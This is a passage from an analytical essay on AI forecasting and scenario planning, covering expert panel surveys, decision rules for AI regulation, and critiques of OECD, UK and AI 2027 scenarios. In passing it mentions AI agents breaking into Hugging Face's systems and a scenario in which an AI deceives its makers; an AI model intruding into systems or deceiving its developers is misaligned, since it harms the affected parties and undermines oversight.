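| Average expert's answer | 28% | 49% | 23% |

The 49% is what remains after subtracting the other two percentages from 100%. Murphy and colleagues originally reported a 23% chance of rapid progress, but they had asked what share of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030, when the institute will put the question "Which scenario best matches the level of AI capabilities progress to date?" A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), pointed out the discrepancy. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a corrected version,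 in which the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most resembles rapid progress.

The two readings can differ greatly. Suppose one expert is certain that the panel will split 28%, 49% and 23%, so she gives rapid progress no chance of winning the vote. Another thinks the panel will be unanimous, with a 23% chance that everyone chooses rapid progress. Both would have given the institute the same three numbers.

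The 28% also does not measure the chance that AI stalls. Someone who expects no improvement after 2025 has to choose slow progress because it is the closest option, even though it includes robots that load dishwashers. The panel's figures therefore cannot simply supply the probabilities missing from the OECD scenarios. On self-contained software tasks, AI had already passed the mark for slow progress by February 2026, when METR's measurements implied a 50% chance of success on tasks that take people about 12 hours. Limited progress in robotics and novel writing may still keep the panel from choosing a faster scenario in 2030.

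In their section on capabilities by 2030, Bengio and colleagues place the four OECD scenarios alongside several of the institute's forecasts but do not use these three percentages. They cite the panel's expectation that AI will consume about 7% of US electricity in 2030, and its median forecast that AI will solve 75% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by then. They also give probabilities for a scenario close to "Progress Accelerates", in which AI soon makes six years' worth of progress in two. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

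These last two figures deserve less weight than the panel's. They come from a pilot by the institute and METR (2025) with eight experts and ten superforecasters. With only eight experts, inviting one or two different people could have moved their median considerably.

### The record so far

The institute can judge forecasters' accuracy from an earlier tournament. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part in 2022, and the answers to 38 of their near-term questions were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%.

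The newer panel shows signs of the same error. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. The same experts gave even odds that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Their two medians imply that the horizon will take at least 29 months to double after 2026. If it kept doubling every seven months, it would pass eight hours in early 2027.

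The FrontierMath forecast seems to have failed even faster. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The panel's median forecast of 75% for 2030 was for the three easier tiers, on which the model would probably do at least as well. About 23% of the experts were much closer, expecting a score of at least 90% by 2030. Asking superforecasters instead would probably not have helped much. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the two groups mostly forecast similar progress, and where they disagree, experts tend to expect more.

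Forecasters don't always err in this direction. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that forecasters had overshot on some measures for 2025, but it did not think they should change their views much as a result. Most of these tests concern benchmarks, which are easier to check than effects on society. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that nobody yet knows whether people who forecast well over a few years also do so over longer periods.

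The wording of a question can affect a forecast as much as the choice of forecaster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists framing, anchoring and the selection of respondents among the weaknesses of expert surveys. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. The median date for every occupation was 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks.

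Even a clear answer can be misread. The panel's median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and, if that happens, puts the median date at 2050. Taken together, these medians give a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and the chance reaches 50% about seven years later. The headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore overstates the panel's view.

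Averages also hide disagreement. Across the panel's first questions, 51% of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Some experts gave similar numbers for opposite reasons. One group saw a financial bubble in data centre construction, while another expected AI agents to earn enough to pay for the data centres. A government would need different policies for a crash than for a boom, and could not choose between them from a shared median.

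I think these forecasts are still worth publishing beside the scenarios. We could detect their errors and learn from them, which we can't do with a scenario that has no probability. But their record does not support treating 20% and 25% as different, so a decision that depends on such a difference needs some other basis.

### Choosing between rules

Governments can make some decisions without probabilities. Suppose a government is choosing between three sets of rules for AI developers and considers three possible futures. Light rules impose few requirements, strict rules restrict development from the start, and staged rules tighten as AI becomes more capable. The scores for how well the country does are invented.

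| Rules | AI stalls | Steady progress | Dangerous acceleration | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 8 | −40 | −40 | 40 |
| Staged | 7 | 9 | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Strict | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

A very cautious government would compare each policy's worst score and pick the strict rules, whose worst score is 0. This method, known as maximin, considers only the worst case. A government using it would choose the strict rules even if dangerous acceleration had one chance in a billion, and even if AI that stalled or progressed steadily could cure every disease under light rules.

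Another method uses regret, the gap between a choice's score and the best score available in the same future. If AI stalls, the strict rules score 2 and the light rules score 10, so the strict rules have a regret of 8. The staged rules have regrets of 3, 0 and 5. Their largest regret is therefore 5, compared with 8 for the strict rules and 40 for the light rules. A government that wants to keep its largest regret as small as possible would pick the staged rules.

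Minimising regret has the odd flaw that adding an option nobody would choose can change the choice among the others. Suppose an official adds a fourth option, a complete halt to AI development, which scores −20 in the first two futures and +4 in the third. Its largest regret is 30, so nobody using this method would choose it. But it raises the best score under dangerous acceleration from 0 to 4, so the largest regret of the staged rules becomes 9, while that of the strict rules stays at 8. A government using this method would therefore switch from staged to strict rules. An official who wanted strict rules could exploit this by adding such an option to the list.

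If the government does have probabilities, it can compare average scores. Let p be the probability of dangerous acceleration, and let the other two futures share the rest equally. The averages are

light: 9 × (1 − p) − 40p = 9 − 49p

staged: 8 × (1 − p) − 5p = 8 − 13p

strict: 2.5 × (1 − p) = 2.5 − 2.5p.

Light rules beat staged ones only if 9 − 49p is greater than 8 − 13p, which requires p to be below 1/36, or about 2.8%. A future that nearly everyone considers unlikely can therefore determine which policy is best, and an assessment that left it out as improbable would lead the government to the wrong choice. Strict rules do best only if p is above 11/21, or about 52%.

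Between those limits, the staged rules have the highest average. An expert who puts the danger at 5% and one who puts it at 50% should therefore recommend the same rules, and the government doesn't need to settle their disagreement. A wide interval can be enough in this way, while a narrower one from 1% to 10% is less helpful because it includes the 2.8% limit, where the best choice changes.

The same point applies to the pilot's figures of 20% and 8%, which are for very fast progress, whether or not it is dangerous. If one in ten such speed-ups were dangerous, the chance of a dangerous one would be 2% or 0.8%, and both groups should prefer light rules. If half were dangerous, the chance would be 10% or 4%, and both should prefer staged rules. The groups would want different rules only if between about 14% and 35% of speed-ups were dangerous. With these scores, a government would often learn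 more by asking how dangerous a speed-up would be than by asking again how likely it is.

The limit of 1 in 36 also depends on how we split the remaining probability between the other two futures. Light rules do better than staged ones if AI stalls, but slightly worse under steady progress. If we split the remainder 28 to 49, the ratio of the panel's answers for slow and moderate progress, the limit would fall to 1 in 78. If a stall had less than a quarter of the remainder, light rules would do worse than staged ones at any level of danger.

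The limit also depends on the scores. If light rules led to −400 instead of −40 under dangerous acceleration, the limit would be 1 in 396. No forecaster has a record that would let us distinguish a 1-in-300 chance from a 1-in-500 chance of something that has never happened. So probabilities are least reliable for the extreme futures in which small differences matter most, and Grübler and Nakicenovic's suspicion of precise numbers is justified for those futures.

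### Plans that can change

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a more systematic approach called robust decision making, set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a plan and look for futures in which it fails, instead of predicting the future and choosing the best plan for it. A computer tests the plan against hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, and the analysts work out what the failures have in common. They then change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again. They ask about probability only at the end, in a form that people find easier to answer, such as whether the conditions are likely enough to justify the cost of the change.

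A water agency in southern California used the method to test its long-term plan against climate change. The plan tended to fail under a combination of less rain, less water from other regions and less rain soaking into the ground. The managers did not have to agree on a rainfall forecast to see that they should save more water and store more underground.

The method is weaker for AI because nobody has a model of AI's effects on society comparable to the water agency's working model of its supplies. Analysts also still have to judge likelihood when they decide which assumptions to test, because every plan would fail if they included all imaginable disasters and survive if they included only mild ones. But officials could use a simpler version with the scenarios they already have. They could identify the scenarios in which a policy fails, then ask how likely those would have to be before they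 would change the policy.

A robust plan often includes a commitment to revise it later. London's flood plan for the Thames, published in 2012, does not depend on a single forecast of sea level. The authorities monitor ten indicators, including sea level, and can bring forward or postpone major works depending on the results. They have to decide on a replacement for the Thames Barrier decades before they need one, because planning and building it takes so long.

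Warning signs for AI have to allow for the same kind of delay. Suppose a government wants a law in force by the time AI agents can do a month of skilled work (170 hours) at even odds, and the law takes two years to pass and implement. If the time horizon doubles every d months, the government has to begin when the horizon reaches

170 / 2^(24/d) hours.

This is about 16 hours if the doubling time is seven months, and 2 hours and 40 minutes if it is four months. If The Information is right that leading models now complete tasks of about a working week, AI is past both levels, and a government with this aim should already have started. If legislation is slower or progress is faster, AI will look less impressive when the government has to start, and it will be harder to persuade a parliament to act.

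Bengio and colleagues call contingency planning across several scenarios "essential", and suggest monitoring AI's performance on real-world tasks, the rate of algorithmic innovation and new kinds of capability. The Government Office for Science also wants its scenarios to help give early warning. To turn such indicators into a plan, a government has to decide in advance which readings will trigger which actions. It also needs more than one measure, since METR's earlier set of tasks became too easy to measure the best models just as those models were improving fastest.

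An agreed trigger is useful only if people keep to it. Anthropic changed its conditions for pausing when it no longer liked their consequences, and a government could do the same. Parliament could make this harder by writing the trigger into law and letting an independent body declare when AI has reached it. The staged rules in the table would need such an arrangement, because their score of −5 under dangerous acceleration assumes that the stricter stages take effect on time. If officials postponed them, the country would in practice have light rules and could score −40.

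## What a scenario range can hide

Warning signs are useful only if the scenario range behind them is sound. Some weaknesses of the AI ranges come from how their writers built them, and others appeared only when the earlier sets could be compared with what happened.

### What would have ruled a scenario out

Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too weak to discount any of their four scenarios or eight variants. If no possible finding from the literature review or the interviews would have ruled out a scenario, the researchers could have called all of them plausible before they started.

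Hobbs and colleagues give no such test, although they do judge likelihoods elsewhere in the paper. They write that some algorithmic advances are likely before 2030, and that larger models would probably bring some improvement even if the returns were disappointing. They also cite experts who think quantum computing is unlikely to be useful for machine learning within ten years. Yet they keep the stall in the range, even though the first two of these judgements count against it.

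The 12 futures also leave out, without discussion, the possibility that a capability falls below its late-2024 level. That is reasonable for the best system in existence, because software doesn't wear out. It is less reasonable for the best system available to a hospital in a particular country, which could lose access if a government banned exports of the model or the company withdrew it.

Such a permissive standard makes sense because planners who prepare for a future that never comes waste some effort, but nobody prepares for a future that the writers wrongly leave out. The scenarios can also be tested later against the 2030 figures that each one includes, even if none could be ruled out when Hobbs and colleagues wrote them.

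They could have answered most of the objection by saying in advance what would make them drop a scenario. For example, they might have promised to drop "Progress Stalls" once an AI system had an even chance of completing five-hour software tasks, and "Progress Accelerates" if the best systems still couldn't learn on the job in mid-2029. A ministry could then cross scenarios off the list without waiting for a new edition. Progress could rule out a low scenario at any time, but a high one would remain possible until close to 2030 unless someone found a firm barrier.

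### Nine interviews and a vote

A range also depends on which experts its writers consult. Of the nine people interviewed for the OECD paper, eight work at universities and one at the UK's AI Security Institute. Three of the nine are at British institutions. None is listed as working for an AI company, and none is at an institution in Africa, China or India. Hobbs and colleagues chose them for their knowledge of computer science and robotics, so they were better placed to judge whether a training method would keep working than whether investors would keep paying for it.

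A small group can easily miss a minority opinion. If one expert in ten holds a certain view, there is a 39% chance (0.9⁹) that none of nine randomly picked experts holds it. With 70 experts, the chance is below 0.1%. Neither the OECD nor the UK picked experts at random, so these figures only show how much group size can matter.

For its first scenarios, GO-Science consulted more than 70 people from industry, academia and government, then asked experts to vote on which five of the 13 remaining combinations to develop. A vote tends to favour combinations that many people find interesting. A view that one expert in ten holds would almost certainly come up among 70 people, but could then easily lose the vote. The OECD interviewed far fewer people but did not make them choose, so its range reflected the views of both an expert who thought superintelligence possible by 2030 and another who doubted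 it would come for decades.

Nine interviewees can be enough to find the ends of a range, because that takes people who disagree strongly, and nine well-chosen people can disagree as strongly as 70. An OECD expert group also reviewed the draft. The small number is a bigger problem for the claim that the interviewees expected something like the two middle scenarios, because that claim is about where most expert opinion lies.

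GO-Science also showed its 2023 scenarios to members of the public, in a study it admits was smaller and quicker than it wanted. The participants put safety above greater capability. They found the risks easy to imagine but the opportunities harder to grasp and value. If experts have the same difficulty, a vote for the most interesting scenarios will favour the troubling ones, although GO-Science also deliberately left out largely favourable futures.

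### Why a fuller story seems likelier

Adding detail to a story can make it more believable while making it less probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In one experiment, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been concerned with discrimination as a student. Of 142 students, 85% said she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

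Another of their experiments is closer to scenario writing. In 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%, more than three times as high, for the invasion and suspension together. The longer story seemed more likely because the invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension.

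The Government Office for Science gives reasons of this kind. In Open Frontier, AI progress slows after 2028 because a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and computing power runs short. A reader might well think this more likely than a slowdown after 2028 from any cause, but it can't be, because the broader case includes it. The 2023 edition also has AI-generated pictures, including a family gathering in a park for one scenario and a crisis room full of red screens for another. The pictures probably make both scenarios easier to imagine without being evidence that either will happen.

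Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning, and they became more likely to predict the victory they had imagined. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes asking specialists on Canada and Japan to work through increasingly detailed scenarios for those countries. They raised the probabilities of so many futures that the total came to well over 100%. The open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were the most affected, perhaps because they could see how each story might come true.

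Some evidence also favours scenarios. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that students who had worked with contrasting scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities. Most people's ranges are too narrow, so this is usually an improvement. The two findings are compatible, because someone who was sure of one future may become less sure of it after reading five scenarios and still overestimate the chance of each.

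People also make this error less often when they count cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second, narrower group the higher figure. When the researchers instead asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% made the mistake. An official could likewise imagine 100 futures in which AI progress slows and estimate in how many of them a war causes the slowdown.

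Scenarios need detail so that officials can test policies against them. A capability score of 1 out of 5 isn't enough for this, but an official who reads that AI finds software flaws faster than criminals can exploit them can ask whether a planned cybersecurity budget is still needed. The danger grows as other people add detail. The Government Office for Science encourages departments to write their own, more specific stories based on its scenarios, and each addition will tend to make the future described less probable while making it more vivid.

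### Outside the frame

Every set of scenarios leaves some subjects out. The Government Office for Science describes its framing as "techno-political" and acknowledges that its six uncertainties do not focus on AI's effects on society. It adds that public trust could be one of the most important influences on how widely people use AI, especially if distrust leads the government to intervene. Because its scenarios are policy-free, however, it can't explore that possibility in much depth.

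A development left out of the main scenarios can still prove important. In 2023, GO-Science listed "wildcards", radical developments that it considered possible but unlikely by 2030. In one of them, people become less sociable because AI that seems human meets their social needs. By 2026, a similar development, young people's dependence on AI companions, was part of a main scenario, Slow Burn. A department that read only the five main scenarios in 2023 could have missed this possibility.

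A capability range based on AI's best performance also hides how unevenly AI works. Hobbs and colleagues report that AI translates between widely spoken languages as well as people do, but reasons much less well in languages with little training data. In "Progress Continues", the language score, which is the highest level that systems reach, rises from 3 to 4. But a health ministry whose patients speak a language with little training data may still have AI closer to that in "Progress Stalls".

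The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers such inequalities more fully than the others, and Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praises it for putting poorer countries at the centre of its assessment. But the commentary notes that the panel had only a few months between its first meeting and its report. Fudan would have liked more on several subjects, including who is liable when an AI agent causes damage, how tax and social security should adapt, and what happens if revenue from AI falls far short of the investment in data centres. The commentary also notes that the listed donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and one foundation, so rich countries still pay for much of the work done on behalf of poorer ones. Fudan does not claim that the donors influenced the findings. Its commentary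 is mostly favourable and expresses some pride in the role of Chinese scientists and models, so these criticisms do not come from an opponent of the panel.

Writing by consensus can further narrow what a range covers, as it has in climate science. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets, because scientists could not yet model it well enough to agree on a figure. The IPCC said so, but many readers still took 59 centimetres as the upper limit. Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the search for agreement had led the IPCC to play down this kind of uncertainty. In 2013 the IPCC included changes in ice flow, and its range for a slightly different period rose to 26 to 82 centimetres.

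On capabilities, the AI assessments seem to have avoided this mistake. Bengio and colleagues include both a plateau and a dramatic acceleration, although few of the experts they consulted can consider both equally likely. The criticism applies better to subjects that an assessment excludes. The 2026 Safety Report leaves out bias and copyright, and the UN panel may not consider military AI. Both state these limits openly, but a minister who reads only the summary may assume that its worst scenario is the worst possible one, as readers did with the 59 centimetres.

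Any assessment short enough to use has to leave some things out. Readers can partly make up for this by using several assessments with different frames. For military AI, this works only if one of the assessments covers it, and the UK set does, because its global cooperation axis includes militarisation.

### The 2023 scenarios after three years

The UK's first five scenarios are old enough to compare with events. In an annex to the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science explains what happened to each.

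| 2023 scenario | Successor in 2026 | Main changes in score | Reason the office gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Use from 2 to 1; access from 1 to 2 (3 in the main text) | Shows the lowest plausible use of AI; open models would still be fairly accessible |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 | Now represents a slowdown |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Use from 3 to 5 | Widespread job losses require many firms to adopt AI |
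| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety from 4 to 1; cooperation from 2 to 1 | Fits the themes of unsafe AI and an AI race |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | Access from 5 to 2 | Overlapped with the scenario above |

Because the scores are relative, a 1 for capability in 2026 describes better AI than a 1 did in 2023. The Wild West kept its other four scores, and its successor differs mainly in giving more space to the opportunities of open models. Merging the two most advanced scenarios removed a type of future in which anyone can run and alter the most capable AI.

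The office's reasons mostly concern whether each story makes sense, not whether events have borne it out. The change to AI Disrupts the Workforce corrects a flaw that the experts could have noticed in 2023, since AI can hardly replace workers throughout the economy if only a moderate number of firms use it. They probably missed the problem because the original procedure treated jobs as part of the uncertainty about use, so they didn't have to compare the two.

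Some of the 2023 stories can be checked more directly, because GO-Science listed "turning points in 2025" that would lead to them. In the Wild West scenario, authoritarian states would begin to sell capable AI services worldwide at competitive prices, and some British people would use them while many others stayed cautious. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, and China has since taken the lead in open-weight AI. The scenarios are dated January 2024, so the prediction was a success, although GO-Science did not publish it until April 2025.

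In the lead-up to the Knife's Edge scenario, a major breakthrough in the design of AI systems would relieve fears that scaling had reached its limit, and competition would lead companies to develop better systems rapidly. The competition did happen. Models that reason step by step had roughly the effect expected of the breakthrough, though they came mainly from a new way of training. The medical breakthrough that was supposed to swing public opinion behind AI in the same year is harder to find.

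So 2025 contained events from at least two of the five scenarios, as GO-Science had expected when it wrote that the real future would probably mix them. This makes the successes less impressive, because an office that lists enough events under enough scenarios will be right about some of them. The Wild West and the Knife's Edge have seven turning points between them, and several, such as better tools for online fraud and rapid progress through competition, were already easy to foresee. To judge the office's foresight, we would also need to count the failures, which the annex does not do.

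### A floor that keeps rising

The evidence so far is clearer for the lower ends of the ranges. In AI Disappoints, the lowest capability scenario of 2023, the AI of 2030 still struggles with complex reasoning and usually needs close supervision, and only organisations that have overcome practical obstacles use partly autonomous agents. According to the Government Office for Science, by June 2026 AI already worked with a high degree of autonomy and surpassed experts in some fields, so it had exceeded the scenario's 2030 level of capability about four years early.

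The rest of AI Disappoints could still come true, because investment can fall much more easily than capability. In the scenario, disappointed investors move their money to fusion energy and quantum computing. So far the opposite has happened, with capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubling between 2023 and 2025.

The OECD's floor lasted less time. In "Progress Stalls", the time horizon for software stops growing at about four and a half hours. Hobbs and colleagues note that AI would reach this level in about six months if the trend continued. But when their paper came out in February 2026, the horizon was already about 12 hours, so AI had passed the floor on this measure. METR had revised its tests in between, but the revision would have to account for a factor of 2.6 to explain the whole difference.

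Whether the models of 2026 have passed the rest of the scenario depends on the capability:

- In mathematics they have. "Progress Stalls" allows for AI that can do some university-level mathematics, while GPT-6 Astra has solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier.
- On realistic research tasks they may not have, since OpenAI's own figures suggest a horizon of only about three hours. These tasks are messier than the ones behind the OECD's figure, however, so this is not a like-for-like comparison.
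- In robotics and social skills, gains in coding and mathematics tell us very little.

Even in the scenario's variant "AI as a Narrow Tool", where AI gets better only at coding and mathematics, it can't link tasks together to reach a larger goal. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 must have done something like that. A planner can still use the OECD's floor for robots, but no longer for software.

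The Government Office for Science set a higher minimum for its scenarios in June 2026, leaving out a plateau at the current level of AI. Even in its two slow scenarios, progress slows only after 2028. The office had several months of evidence that Hobbs and colleagues lacked. It also had a slightly different aim, which was to write scenarios that would challenge policy, and a future with the same AI as today would do little of that.

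The OECD's lowest scenario was too low to remain useful for long, while the UK's is high enough that departments would be unprepared if progress stopped. If AI stopped improving now, with software horizons at about a working week, the result would fall between the OECD's "Progress Stalls" and "Progress Slows" scenarios, but below the UK's whole range. A department that relies on the UK scenarios could easily cover this gap by testing its plans against the AI that already exists.

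Raising the low end of a scenario range in response to evidence is sensible. It becomes a problem only if nobody keeps a record of the old one, because each new range then looks as if it had been right all along.

### A grade of 65%

The AI Futures Project has gone further than the official bodies by grading its own predictions. In early 2026 it compared what *AI 2027* had predicted for 2025 with what happened, and found that progress on the quantities it could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. It has since revised its assessment, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

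At 65% of the pace, a year's worth of predicted progress takes about 18 months. If we stretch the story at this rate from its publication in April 2025, the committee's vote on whether to slow down moves from October 2027 to February 2029. In the ending without a slowdown, superintelligence arrives in about May 2029 instead of December 2027. That would be a large error for a company planning its next product. The delay would also help a government that needs several years to pass a law and hire inspectors, but the government would still be short of time.

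The calculation assumes that the story slows down evenly, which it may not. Most of the progress in the later part of *AI 2027* comes from AI that speeds up AI research. If that effect is stronger than *AI 2027* assumes, events could catch up with the original dates, and if it is weak, they may never reach the story's later stages. The grade covers only the opening year, so it is not evidence about whether an AI system would deceive its makers or whether a committee would vote to continue, the parts of the story that people argue about most.

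The authors have an interest in the result, and they chose which predictions to count. But readers can dispute their grade because the original predictions included dates and quantities. The Government Office for Science doesn't describe what should have happened by the end of 2026 in its Slow Burn scenario, so no one could say whether that scenario is running at 65% of its predicted pace.

The grade also shows how much a judgment of AI progress depends on the forecast used for comparison. Progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* had forecast, but a few months later software horizons were well ahead of all the OECD's extrapolations. Someone who had read only one of the two would have misjudged how surprising the period was.

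### What one history can test

The best capability that any AI system has shown can rise but not fall, because withdrawing a system does not change what it has done. Events can therefore refute a scenario for 2030 before that year arrives. If AI can already do more than the lowest scenario allows for 2030, that scenario is wrong, but the range as a whole has not failed, because the true outcome may still lie higher within it. If AI did more in 2028 than the highest scenario allows for 2030, the whole range would have failed.

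An outcome in the middle of the range doesn't show that the rest of the range was plausible. If someone rolls a die once and gets a three, this is no evidence that it could have been a six, since the die might have a three on every side. Likewise, if AI progress in 2030 matches "Progress Slows", we still won't know whether "Progress Accelerates" was ever a real possibility, because we will have observed only one of the futures.

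A very wide range also contains the outcome more easily than a narrow one, without being better. Forecasters deal with this by penalising width. Suppose a forecaster states a range from l to u and gives a chance α that the outcome will fall outside it. A common score, where lower is better, is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the range).

The OECD's lowest and highest scenarios imply about 1 and 15 doublings of the software horizon between October 2025 and June 2030. A hypothetical rival forecast ranges from 6 to 10. If each range has a stated 80% chance of containing the actual number, α is 0.2 and each doubling outside the range adds a 10-point penalty.

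| Doublings by June 2030 | Score for 1 to 15 | Score for 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 4 |
| 12 | 14 | 24 |

Both ranges contain 8, but the rival scores better because it is narrower. If the answer is 12, the rival is penalized because 12 falls outside its range. We can't actually score the OECD's range this way, because Hobbs and colleagues decline to attach a probability to it, which leaves α undefined. There may be good reasons not to give a probability, but without one we also can't tell whether their range was too wide.

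Even if a range came with a probability, one result would prove little. A forecaster whose 80% ranges are well calibrated should be right about 16 times in 20, so we need about 20 ranges to tell her from an overconfident one. The UK's two sets of scenarios and the OECD's set describe the same world over overlapping years, and some of the same people contributed to more than one of them. If AI surprises one group, it will probably surprise the others, so the three sets don't amount to three separate tests.

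Scenario writers could test their forecasts in more ways against a single history by giving ranges for many different things, such as the share of firms that use AI agents, the number of serious cyberattacks and the unemployment rate among recent graduates. Hobbs and colleagues have started doing this, with figures for seven kinds of task in each scenario. In 2030 we will be able to check their ranges for driving and navigating websites as well as for software, and we should be able to distinguish an error that a shared cause produced in all seven from one that affected only software.
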